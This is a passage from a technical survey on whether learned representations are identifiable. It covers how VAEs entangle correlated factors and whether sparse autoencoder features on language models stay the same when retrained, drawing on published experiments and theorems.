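where a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms. A model with this code would generate the pair $(2,-2)$ as often as $(2,2)$, although $(2,2)$ is about 50 million times as likely in the data. The loss depends heavily on the correlation, from 0.05 nats at a correlation of 0.3 to 1.16 at 0.95.

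The methods designed for disentanglement make this worse. The 0.51 nats are exactly the total correlation of the disentangled latents, which FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise a second time, and a β-VAE multiplies the loss by β. (Sparse autoencoders face a similar pressure from their own penalty.)

Other entangled codes fit the prior equally well, including any rotation of $u$ and $v$. The noise in a VAE gives a reason to expect the sum and difference in particular. If the two factors change the image equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, $u$ and $v$ are the only pair among these codes that also change the image in perpendicular directions, and Rolínek and colleagues showed that VAEs favour such pairs. These arguments concern only the best possible fit. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks reach it, or whether some other bias leads them to the disentangled code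 instead.

### What the models learned

Träuble and colleagues trained the same six VAE methods as the 2019 study, with six strengths of the extra term and five seeds, which makes 180 models for each dataset and correlation strength. They correlated one pair of factors at a time and left the others independent. With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they drew training images with probability

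$$p(c_1,c_2)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_1-c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. For factors with many evenly spaced values, the settings 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16, so the strongest is close to the correlation in the worked example.

To measure entanglement, they used boosted trees to compute the importance of each latent for each factor, as for DCI, and linked a factor to a latent when that importance exceeded a threshold. The entanglement score of two factors is the highest threshold at which they are still connected through shared latents. The table gives the average score for the correlated pairs and, for comparison, the median score of all other pairs.

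| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Object colour and object size (Shapes3D) | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Object colour and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
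| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and modest on the other two datasets, where models separated the factors less cleanly even without correlation and so had less separation to lose. On Shapes3D, the methods that penalise total correlation directly degraded most, as the calculation above would suggest. For size and angle, FactorVAE's score rose from 0.03 without correlation to 0.48 at the strongest setting, and β-TCVAE's rose from 0.05 to 0.41. At $\sigma=0.7$ the models still separated the pair fairly well.

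The latents were also entangled in the predicted way. In the model with the best DCI score among the 180 trained on strongly correlated size and angle, one latent changed both factors together along the main line of the correlation. Another changed them in opposite directions, and only within the narrow range that the training images covered. In the worked example, moving $v$ from 0 to 2 raises $c_1$ by 0.63 and lowers $c_2$ by the same amount, while the same move in $u$ raises both by 1.90.

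Most published comparisons would have missed this entanglement. The standard disentanglement scores showed no clear trend with correlation strength, whether Träuble and colleagues computed them on correlated or uncorrelated images. These scores average over all the factors, so one entangled pair can easily be hidden by the others. When the calculation included only the two correlated factors, DCI revealed the entanglement, but the other scores showed a weak trend or none.

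In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) trained over 20,000 models with up to three correlated pairs of factors and tested them on uncorrelated images. On Shapes3D, the median DCI disentanglement of a β-VAE, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 70.7 without correlation, 71.6 with one correlated pair, 55.6 with two and 37.1 with three. On dSprites, which has fewer factors to average over, a single pair lowered it from 32.2 to 9.5.

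### Unfair predictions and unseen combinations

Entangled latents matter when a later model uses the code to predict one factor but should ignore the other, such as a person's sex. Träuble and colleagues measured unfairness with a version of demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution for every value of the protected factor. Unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation, but some unsupervised codes led to unfair predictions even when the factors were uncorrelated, as Locatello and colleagues had found in 2019.

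The worked example suggests how this happens. A predictor of $c_1$ that uses only $u$ responds to $c_2$ just as strongly as to $c_1$. Adding the right amount of $v$ would cancel the influence of $c_2$, so the code contains the information needed for a fair prediction. But $v$ has only a third of $u$'s effect on the factors, and VAEs put more noise into latents with weaker effects, so a predictor trained for accuracy will tend to rely on $v$ too little.

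Entanglement did less harm to reconstruction. Träuble and colleagues tested their best-scoring Shapes3D model on images whose combinations of size and angle had practically zero probability in training, and the model reconstructed them. The training images formed a slanted grid in the plane of the two entangled latents, and the new images extended that grid as expected. In the example, the pair $(2,-2)$ corresponds to $u=0$ and $v=6.3$, far outside the usual range of $v$, but a linear decoder would still return the right factors. The evidence is visual and comes from a handful of the best models, but it is enough to show that a code can stay informative on unfamiliar combinations even when no latent changes size alone.

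### Repairs with a few labels or with pairs

If the two latents only mix the two factors, a small regression can separate them. Träuble and colleagues used labelled images to find the two latents in a trained model that were most important for the correlated factors, then replaced them with linear predictions of those factors. With 100 labels, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it was still 0.15, well above the 0.08 of models trained without correlation. At the middle correlation strength, 100 labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10.

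The linear repair fails when the mixture involves more than two latents, or when a factor has no natural order, as with colour. A small neural network trained with 1,000 labels lowered the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. For size and angle it reached 0.26, worse than linear regression with 100 labels, even though the network's labelled images came from an uncorrelated sample.

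Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked better. The training data do not specify which factor differs. The method, which Locatello and colleagues had proposed in 2020, compares the two images' codes, keeps both values of the latent that differs most, and averages each of the others across the pair. A mixed code does badly under this rule because averaging either latent destroys part of the information about what changed. For example, raising $c_1$ by 0.5 with $c_2$ fixed changes $u$ by 0.26 and $v$ by 0.79.

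On the three Shapes3D variants, the models trained on paired images often reached a perfect DCI score at every correlation strength, and unfairness dropped sharply, sometimes to zero. The pairs did not need to break the correlation. When size changed within a pair, the new size was drawn from those common at that angle, so the change was usually small. The theory of paired examples explains when such pairs suffice. Neighbouring video frames may supply them for a moving robot arm, but nobody can photograph the same person with a different sex or ethnic background and everything else unchanged.

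### Independence fails even with every label

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows that labelling every factor, so that each part of the code can learn its own factor directly, does not solve the problem if training also forces the parts to be independent. If one part determined the first of two correlated factors and another determined the second, the parts would be at least as dependent as the factors are. Independent parts must therefore lose information about at least one factor. With a correlation of 0.8 and no noise, the best pair of independent parts explains only 80 per cent of the variance of each factor.

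Funke and colleagues worked out a noisy version of this case, in which a linear model estimates both factors from measurements with a little noise. They compared three training targets, first on data with the training correlation of 0.8 and then on uncorrelated data:

| Training target | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
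| Accurate prediction and independent latents | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Accurate prediction and conditionally independent latents | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Plain regression does best on the training distribution because it uses each measurement to correct the noise in the other. That correction causes errors when the correlation disappears. Conditional independence scores one percentage point lower on the training distribution, but its score does not drop when the correlation disappears.

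The condition is that the two latents are independent among examples with the same true value of $c_1$, and also among examples with the same true value of $c_2$. Disentangled latents meet this condition however strongly the factors correlate, because without noise, fixing $c_1$ makes the first latent constant, and a constant carries no information about the second latent. Latents that encode the sum and difference of the factors violate it, because once $c_1$ is fixed, both depend only on $c_2$ and each determines the other. The condition therefore allows dependence that comes from the factors themselves and rules out any other dependence between the latents.

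To train larger networks this way, Funke and colleagues group the examples in a batch by their label for one attribute, then shuffle the other parts of the code within each group. A second network tries to distinguish shuffled codes from real ones, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. They tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, after selecting images so that most men smiled and most women did not. An ordinary classifier misclassified 49 per cent of the rare non-smiling men, while the new method misclassified 25 per cent. They did not use VAEs because the VAE objective would have pushed the latents back towards plain independence.

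Someone must know in advance which attributes to separate, and the shuffling works only for attributes with discrete values. Correct labels can also be too coarse. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a model that must classify coloured handwritten digits as odd or even. Suppose that most 8s are red and most 4s are green. Among even digits, the digit's identity then helps predict the colour. Enforcing conditional independence given the label "even" therefore removes information about the digit that the model needs to recognise it as even.

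After Hu and Chen reversed the correlations at test time, Funke and colleagues' method classified 58.5 per cent of the digits correctly, not far above chance and well below the 79.2 per cent of ordinary supervised training. Hu and Chen's own method, which looks for clusters within each label and applies the condition within those clusters instead, reached 85.2 per cent. On sensor recordings of machine faults, where the correlations were natural, conditioning on the labels did raise accuracy, from 72.7 to 78.8 per cent, and conditioning on clusters raised it to 90.7 per cent.

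### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Methods without labels need another substitute for independence. Roth and colleagues require only that every combination of latent values be possible, however rare. Suppose that size and angle both run from 0 to 1 and can occur in any combination. They then meet the requirement, however strongly they are correlated. Their sum and difference (size minus angle) do not, because an image with a sum of 0 and a difference of 1 would need an angle of −0.5, even though each value is possible separately.

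During training, Roth and colleagues recombine the values of each pair of latents across a batch and penalize the distance from the most unusual recombination to the nearest real code. Adding this penalty to a β-VAE on Shapes3D raised median DCI disentanglement from 38.0 to 63.5 when one factor correlated with all the others. With three strongly correlated pairs of factors, the score rose less, from 37.1 to 47.9. Without correlation, the score with the penalty was 91.2. One likely reason for the lower scores with correlated factors is that some possible combinations never appear in a batch. At their setting of $\sigma=0.1$, the smallest size with the largest angle is $e^{50}$ times less likely than a matching size and angle.

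Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, build on the same requirement but test recombinations by decoding them. They swap random latents between two images and train the autoencoder so that the decoded image scores as realistic under a pre-trained image generator and encodes back to the swapped latents. In their comparison, the method had the best DCI scores for properties of a whole image, such as colour. But the standard datasets they used, including Shapes3D, have independent factors, so this result is not evidence that the method works on correlated ones.

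Dependent factors can also be identifiable without labels, as Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) prove in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They assume that every combination of values within a bounded range is possible and that each factor changes the data in a direction perpendicular to the effects of the others, along with some technical smoothness conditions. Both main assumptions are necessary to the argument. If size and angle change the image equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, so do their sum and difference, so the perpendicularity assumption alone does not distinguish the two pairs. When size and angle both run from 0 to 1, the bounded-range assumption rules out the sum and difference, because some of their combinations are impossible. It would not rule them out for the Gaussian factors in the worked example, whose sum and difference can take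 any combination of values. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) likewise defines factors by how they act on the data, so its results hold whatever the correlations between factors.

Simon and colleagues tested their result on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors, using invertible networks with a penalty for effects that were not perpendicular. For dependent factors, they also replaced the fixed independent prior with a learned one, which removes the loss of likelihood in Proposition 1. The networks recovered dependent factors about as well as independent ones, but failed on both without the penalty. However, the synthetic data were constructed to meet the result's assumptions. Factors in real photographs, such as height and foot length, are not guaranteed to change the pixels in perpendicular directions.

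## Sparse autoencoders that change when retrained

The impossibility theorem for VAEs leaves open whether SAEs recover a language model's true features. This is difficult to test directly because nobody knows what those features are. Retraining is a weaker test that doesn't require knowing them. If the activations determine a single set of features and training finds it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same latents, perhaps in a different order.

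Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once using each latent's encoder direction, which helps determine when the latent is active, and once using its decoder atom. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7 (1 means the directions are parallel, 0 perpendicular). Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on the same activations of the small language model Pythia-160M in the same order, shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

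Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a similar description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in a second run was active on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

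### How much of the dictionary comes back

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that instability is not inevitable. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on a different layer of Pythia-160M and found an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched atoms from different runs. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches, whereas Paulo and Belrose counted only latents that met a threshold in both the encoder and the decoder. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose had found that agreement falls as SAEs get larger. In addition, Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Even so, about 83 per cent of their matched atoms had a similarity above 0.58, so most of the dictionary was recognisably similar across runs. Agreement was highest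 for frequent latents, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most active and 0.51 for the rarest.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom similar to the latent's own. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, while about 10 per cent, the unstable group, reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Longer training shrank the unstable group at first, but its share levelled off at about 8 per cent of latents by 10 billion tokens. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity.

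SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were much more stable in this comparison. At about the same L0 as the main TopK model, 81 per cent of their latents were stable and only 0.3 per cent unstable. However, they explained less of the variance in the activations, 83 per cent against 89 per cent for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where their L1 model had many rarely active latents that matched poorly. It's not clear which of the many training differences explains the disagreement.

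Accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE's latents have settled. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For one TopK variant on Gemma-2-2B, training on five million tokens gave only modestly worse reconstruction than the reference, but only 2 per cent of the latents met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared latent. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29 per cent. In two of the three matched pairs printed as examples in the paper, the latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds might therefore be even lower.

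All these figures depend on what counts as the same latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical atoms but never be active together, or have perpendicular atoms but be active on exactly the same inputs. If researchers compare latents by their activity, the result also depends on which texts they use. For example, five SAEs for a tiny story-writing model disagreed with one another roughly 2.6 per cent more on stories about families than on stories about animals.

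### When an input has only one sparse code

Two runs can disagree because they learned different dictionaries, or because they encode the same input differently with the same dictionary. It helps to hold the dictionary fixed first and ask whether an input has only one sparse code. Take four atoms in a plane, two along the axes and two along the diagonals:

$$a_1=(1,0),\quad a_2=(0,1),\quad a_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1),\quad a_4=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$$

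If only one latent may be active, every code is unique, because each atom represents the points on its own line through the origin and the four lines meet only at the origin. For example, the point $(1,1)$ is $1.41\,a_3$ and has no other one-atom code.

If two latents may be active, uniqueness fails, because any two of these atoms can be combined to reach any point in the plane. The point $(2,1)$ has six codes with two active latents. Four of them use only positive values, as most SAEs require:

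| Atoms | Values of the two latents | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 2 and 1 | 3.00 |
| $a_1$ and $a_3$ | 1 and 1.41 | 2.41 |
| $a_3$ and $a_4$ | 2.12 and 0.71 | 2.83 |
| $a_2$ and $a_4$ | 3 and 2.83 | 5.83 |

All four reconstruct the point exactly with an L0 of 2, so the TopK objective does not prefer any of them. An L1 penalty always favours $a_1$ and $a_3$, which may partly explain why L1 SAEs often agree better across seeds. But if the point was made from $a_1$ and $a_2$, the L1 code will be wrong in the same way in every run.

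Such ties can occur only when the dictionary's spark is small enough. The spark is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that a combination of them with non-zero weights adds up to zero. The spark of the four atoms is 3, because no two are parallel but $a_1+a_2-\sqrt2\,a_3=0$. Codes with at most $k$ active latents are unique for every input exactly when the spark is greater than $2k$, because subtracting two different codes for the same input leaves a combination of at most $2k$ atoms that adds up to zero. With these four atoms in the plane, one-atom codes are unique because $2k=2$ is below the spark, while two-atom codes can tie because $2k=4$ is above it.

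Any $d+1$ atoms in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so a large dictionary can have unique codes with $k$ active latents only if $2k$ is at most $d$. A 768-dimensional layer with 40 active latents is well within this limit, and its codes are unique provided that no group of 80 or fewer atoms is linearly dependent.

The spark rules out exact ties, but SAEs reconstruct their inputs only approximately, so near ties matter too. The restricted isometry property (RIP) excludes these as well. Writing the dictionary as a matrix $D$ with the atoms as columns, it requires

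$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Dz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for some $\delta$ below 1 and every $z$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries. In words, any $2k$ atoms must be nearly perpendicular, with a smaller $\delta$ meaning closer to perpendicular. Suppose that two codes $z$ and $z'$ both reconstruct an input to within a distance $\varepsilon$. Then $D(z-z')$ has length at most $2\varepsilon$, so the codes differ by at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. For one-atom codes in the plane, $\delta$ is 0.71, the cosine of the 45 degrees between neighbouring atoms. An error of 0.1 then allows the codes to differ by at most 0.37. With two nearly parallel atoms, $\delta$ would be close to 1, and an SAE could switch from one atom to the other with almost no change in the reconstruction.

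### When the data determine the dictionary

Now suppose we know the data but not the dictionary. If every input uses exactly one of the four atoms, the data lie on four lines through the origin. Any four atoms that reproduce the data with one active latent each must point along those lines, so the dictionary is unique up to order, sign and length. If the inputs use two atoms at a time, in all combinations and amounts, they cover the whole plane, and four atoms in different directions would reproduce them just as well.

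Song and colleagues adapt a general theorem from earlier work on dictionary learning. If a dictionary of $K$ atoms gives unique codes with $k$ active latents, the theorem guarantees that a suitable set of $k\binom{K}{k}^2$ inputs determines the dictionary up to the order and scale of its atoms. That is 16 inputs for four atoms used one at a time, but more than $10^{194}$ for 4,096 atoms used 40 at a time. No real dataset can contain that many inputs, although far fewer may be enough in practice.

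The theorem also requires perfect reconstruction. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards all the required conditions, and that this explains why its dictionaries can be consistent. Such a tendency is plausible, but the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained left about 11 per cent of the variance unexplained.

The argument works better on artificial data. Song and colleagues built inputs from 16 known features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. A TopK SAE with the right number of latents and the right $k$ learned atoms with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for an L1 model. They then trained an SAE with 160 latents on data with 80 features. Its average similarity to the true features was still 0.95, but the average similarity between runs was 0.77. The first average covers only the 80 best matches, while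 the second covers all 160 latents. An SAE can therefore contain nearly every true feature and still look unstable because of its surplus latents.

### The same dictionary with different codes

People read and change an SAE's codes, so they need the codes to agree between training runs as well as the dictionaries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same code for almost every input, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Two runs can agree in this way without their latents matching any true features.

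Their first theorem proves that a fixed dictionary does not guarantee fixed codes. The construction, which resembles the example of four atoms in the plane, uses a dictionary that contains two perpendicular atoms and two tilted ones that span the same plane. One encoder represents each input's component in this plane with the perpendicular pair, and another uses the tilted pair. Both encoders are continuous, equally sparse and equally accurate, but they never use the same latents for this component.

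This shows only that bad dictionaries exist. The experiments are better evidence that SAEs learn them. Two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.81 between matched atoms, almost the same as Song and colleagues had found, but the overlap between their active latents was only 0.40. The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Each run has 40 active latents per input, so an overlap of 0.40 means that the two runs share about 23.

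To guarantee stable codes, Nelson and colleagues start from the restricted isometry property, but nobody can check it on a dictionary of this size because there are about $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096. Their approximate version checks only combinations that occur, which are the latents active on either of two observed inputs. The guarantee therefore covers only data like those in training, and a new combination of features could still have an ambiguous code.

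The latents must also occur in varied combinations. For each latent, there must be two inputs that share that active latent and no other. For any two latents, there must be two inputs that share no active latents, with the first latent active in one input and the second active in the other.

The proof relies on this variety to identify individual atoms. The atoms active on an input span a flat region of activation space; two atoms, for example, span a plane. When two inputs share a single latent, their flat regions cross along that latent's atom. A second SAE that reconstructs the same data accurately must have nearly the same flat regions, so its regions cross along nearly the same line, and that line must be one of its own atoms. Matching these lines therefore matches the atoms in the two dictionaries. If two latents always occurred together, no crossing would identify either of them, and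 any other pair of atoms spanning the same plane would work equally well. The latents' values must also vary enough to fill each flat region. Nelson and colleagues found their original version of this assumption too weak when they formalised the proofs in the proof checker Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, and they replaced it with a stronger one.

Under these conditions, the differences between two runs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. But for 40 active latents and inputs of length 1, the theorem requires an error of at most about 0.007 on every input, even if the atoms are perpendicular. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.38, so the theorem does not apply to the SAEs in the experiments.

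### What the iSAE gains

Nelson and colleagues turned the theory into changes to the TopK design. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) keeps the $k$ latents with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. A single atom can then represent both a direction and its opposite, for which an ordinary SAE needs two atoms. The iSAE also has a penalty that pushes atoms towards being perpendicular when they are likely to be active together. For each input, the penalty takes the set $S$ of the $2k$ latents with the largest values before the cut-off and computes

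$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i\ne j}}(d_i^{\top}d_j)^2$$

which is zero if all the atoms in $S$ are perpendicular and 0.5 for a pair like $a_1$ and $a_3$. A further version, iSAE-ME, replaces the single encoding step with five. Each step starts from the code that the previous one produced, so the encoder can correct its choice of latents.

The table compares pairs of runs on synthetic data with 4,096 randomly chosen true atoms and on activations of Pythia-160M. "Atoms" is the average similarity of matched atoms, and "codes" is the overlap of active latents.

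| Model | Atoms, synthetic | Codes, synthetic | Atoms, Pythia | Codes, Pythia | Squared error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| TopK by absolute value | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

The gains on synthetic data are very large, but the comparison is not quite fair to TopK because the true codes contained negative values, which TopK can represent only by using a second atom. The results do show that one cause of the unstable codes was the one-step encoder, and that the dictionaries were good enough. When Nelson and colleagues kept the absolute-value model's dictionaries but replaced its encoder with a slower step-by-step search for the best atoms, the overlap rose from 0.49 to 0.91.

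On Pythia, by contrast, allowing negative values produced most of the gain in stability, and adding the penalty then lowered the overlap. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction, but its codes were slightly less stable than those of plain TopK. The slower search gave an overlap of only 0.40, against 0.63 for the trained encoder. On activations of the image model DINOv2, the iSAE had the most stable codes, at 0.59 against 0.52 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mainly from optimisation.

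### When the latents recover true features

Other theorems concern whether an SAE recovers the features that generated the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE without biases or a sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder share weights. It assumes that independent, non-negative features $x$ produce the activations $Wx$, and that features with overlapping directions are arranged as opposed pairs or polygons, as in the toy models of superposition. It shows that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error, but the latents are then $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx)$, which can differ greatly from $x$.

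One of their examples has three features with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The two opposed features mostly cancel, so the activations are $(0.5,0.2)$. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which was the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. In a second example, three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane, like the colours in the earlier illustration of superposition. Their values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

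No encoder could have avoided these failures, because other feature values would produce the same activations as the true ones. But the same SAE also fails when the true values can be recovered from the activations. Suppose only two of the three features at 120 degrees are active, with values 0.4 and 0.2. This is the only non-negative code for that point with at most two active latents, so a better encoder could find it. The formula returns 0.3 for the first feature and 0 for the second, because each active feature subtracts half its own value from the other's signal.

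Cui and colleagues prove that the simple SAE recovers all the features exactly in the limit where at most one is active at a time, and that the solution is then unique if there are as many latents as features. They conclude that SAEs generally fail unless features are extremely sparse. This is convincing for the simple SAE but less so for SAEs in general, whose biases can suppress weak interference and whose encoders need not copy the decoder. As a partial remedy, they propose giving less weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions that mix many features.

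Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, reach a more favourable result by changing how the SAE is trained. They also model activations as sparse, non-negative mixtures of unknown features, which may outnumber the dimensions. Their algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent is active about as often as intended and never becomes permanently inactive. They prove that this procedure finds all the true features if the data follow their model and meet certain further conditions. This is a stronger kind of result than a theorem about the best possible SAE, which would not show that training can find that SAE.

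A version for real language models divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it learned more consistent latents than TopK and matched the best existing methods on the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction error. The proof doesn't establish that these latents are the language model's true features, because nobody knows whether the model's activations satisfy the proof's assumptions.

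### The shapes that an SAE can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the assumption that features have a shape the SAE can capture. Each latent in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, as is each latent in a JumpReLU SAE, which adds a learned threshold for each latent. These designs can give a concept its own latent only if a flat boundary separates it from all other concepts. In a TopK SAE, only the $k$ latents with the largest values are active. The paper shows that this suits concepts that differ in angle. But using the same $k$ for every input is appropriate only if all concepts need the same number of dimensions.

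Language models sometimes violate both assumptions. Some features depend on the length of the activation vector as well as its direction, and the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. Hindupur and colleagues conclude, as Locatello and colleagues did for VAEs, that a model's built-in tendencies must fit the structure of the data. Two kinds of SAE can therefore find different concepts even when their reconstruction error and sparsity are similar.

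Features that share a plane could also explain some of the instability between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, eight active at a time, and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true ones, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the dictionary's spark is at most three, and many different atoms can represent the same data.

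In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs also occupied much the same subspace, although the individual atoms differed. For a concept like the days of the week, the real unit may be a plane, and that plane may have no uniquely correct set of atoms.

### Stable, true and meaningful latents

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE. They pooled atoms from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and trained briefly from there. It reconstructed GPT-2's activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. This stability is useful for anyone who wants to reuse labels from one run in another, but an atom that reappears may still not match a real feature. As with VAEs that learn matching representations, a shared bias could lead every run to the same wrong latent, such as a mixture of two correlated features.

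SAEs can also differ between training runs without being wrong. If an SAE has more latents than it needs, the extra ones can lower agreement between runs even when every run has found the true features. An SAE too small to represent all of those features may learn a different subset each time. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* argues that two SAEs that yield different candidate mechanisms cannot both be correct. This is true if each is meant as the complete and only account of the model, but two partial lists can differ and both be correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises researchers to report stability across seeds and to treat SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

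A latent's interpretability is separate from its stability, but the two are related. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in each matched pair and rate the descriptions' similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with the most similar atoms averaged 8.3, and those with the least similar averaged 1.7. In GPT-2, 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a substring (a fragment of text, such as part of a word), compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. Stable latents were also more likely to have descriptions that predicted their activity perfectly.

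These are only tendencies. The Supreme Court latent had a clear and accurate description but no counterpart in the other run. A latent could also be stable and true even if no one could name it.

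## Synthetic data where the training objective prefers mixed features

Retraining shows whether SAEs learn the same features, but those features can still be wrong. Synthetic data allow a stricter test because researchers choose the true features, so they can build the correct SAE by hand and see how well it scores on the training objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Sparse but Wrong*. When an SAE had to use fewer latents than the data had active features, the correct dictionary reconstructed the data worse than one that mixed features, and training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary. Similarly, an independent prior in a VAE favours entangled codes when the factors are correlated.

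### Five known features, then fifty

Each synthetic input is a sum of perpendicular feature directions, each multiplied by a positive strength. The smaller dataset has five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of active features, is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

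Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on these data. BatchTopK applies the TopK cut-off across a whole batch instead of to each input, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs and its average need not be a whole number. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0, but not of one another's features. This SAE started from the correct dictionary, so poor initialization does not explain the mixing.

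The latents for the other features contained a negative component of feature 0 when it was negatively correlated with those features, and no component of it when there was no correlation. Negative mixing may be the bigger problem in language, where most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a little of "minus Harry Potter" only because the two rarely appear in the same text.

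The larger dataset has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with randomly chosen correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again recovered every feature. At 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was affected, and those for the most frequent features were affected most. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then limited the correct dictionary to an L0 of 5 and compared it with the mixed SAE of the same L0 on 100,000 inputs. The mean squared error was 2.73 for the mixed SAE and 4.88 for the correct dictionary.

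Raising L0 later in training does not fully correct the features an SAE learned when L0 was too low. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually decreased to 11 learned the correct features, but one whose L0 started at 2 and increased to 11 still ended with many wrong ones.

### Why a small tilt lowers the error

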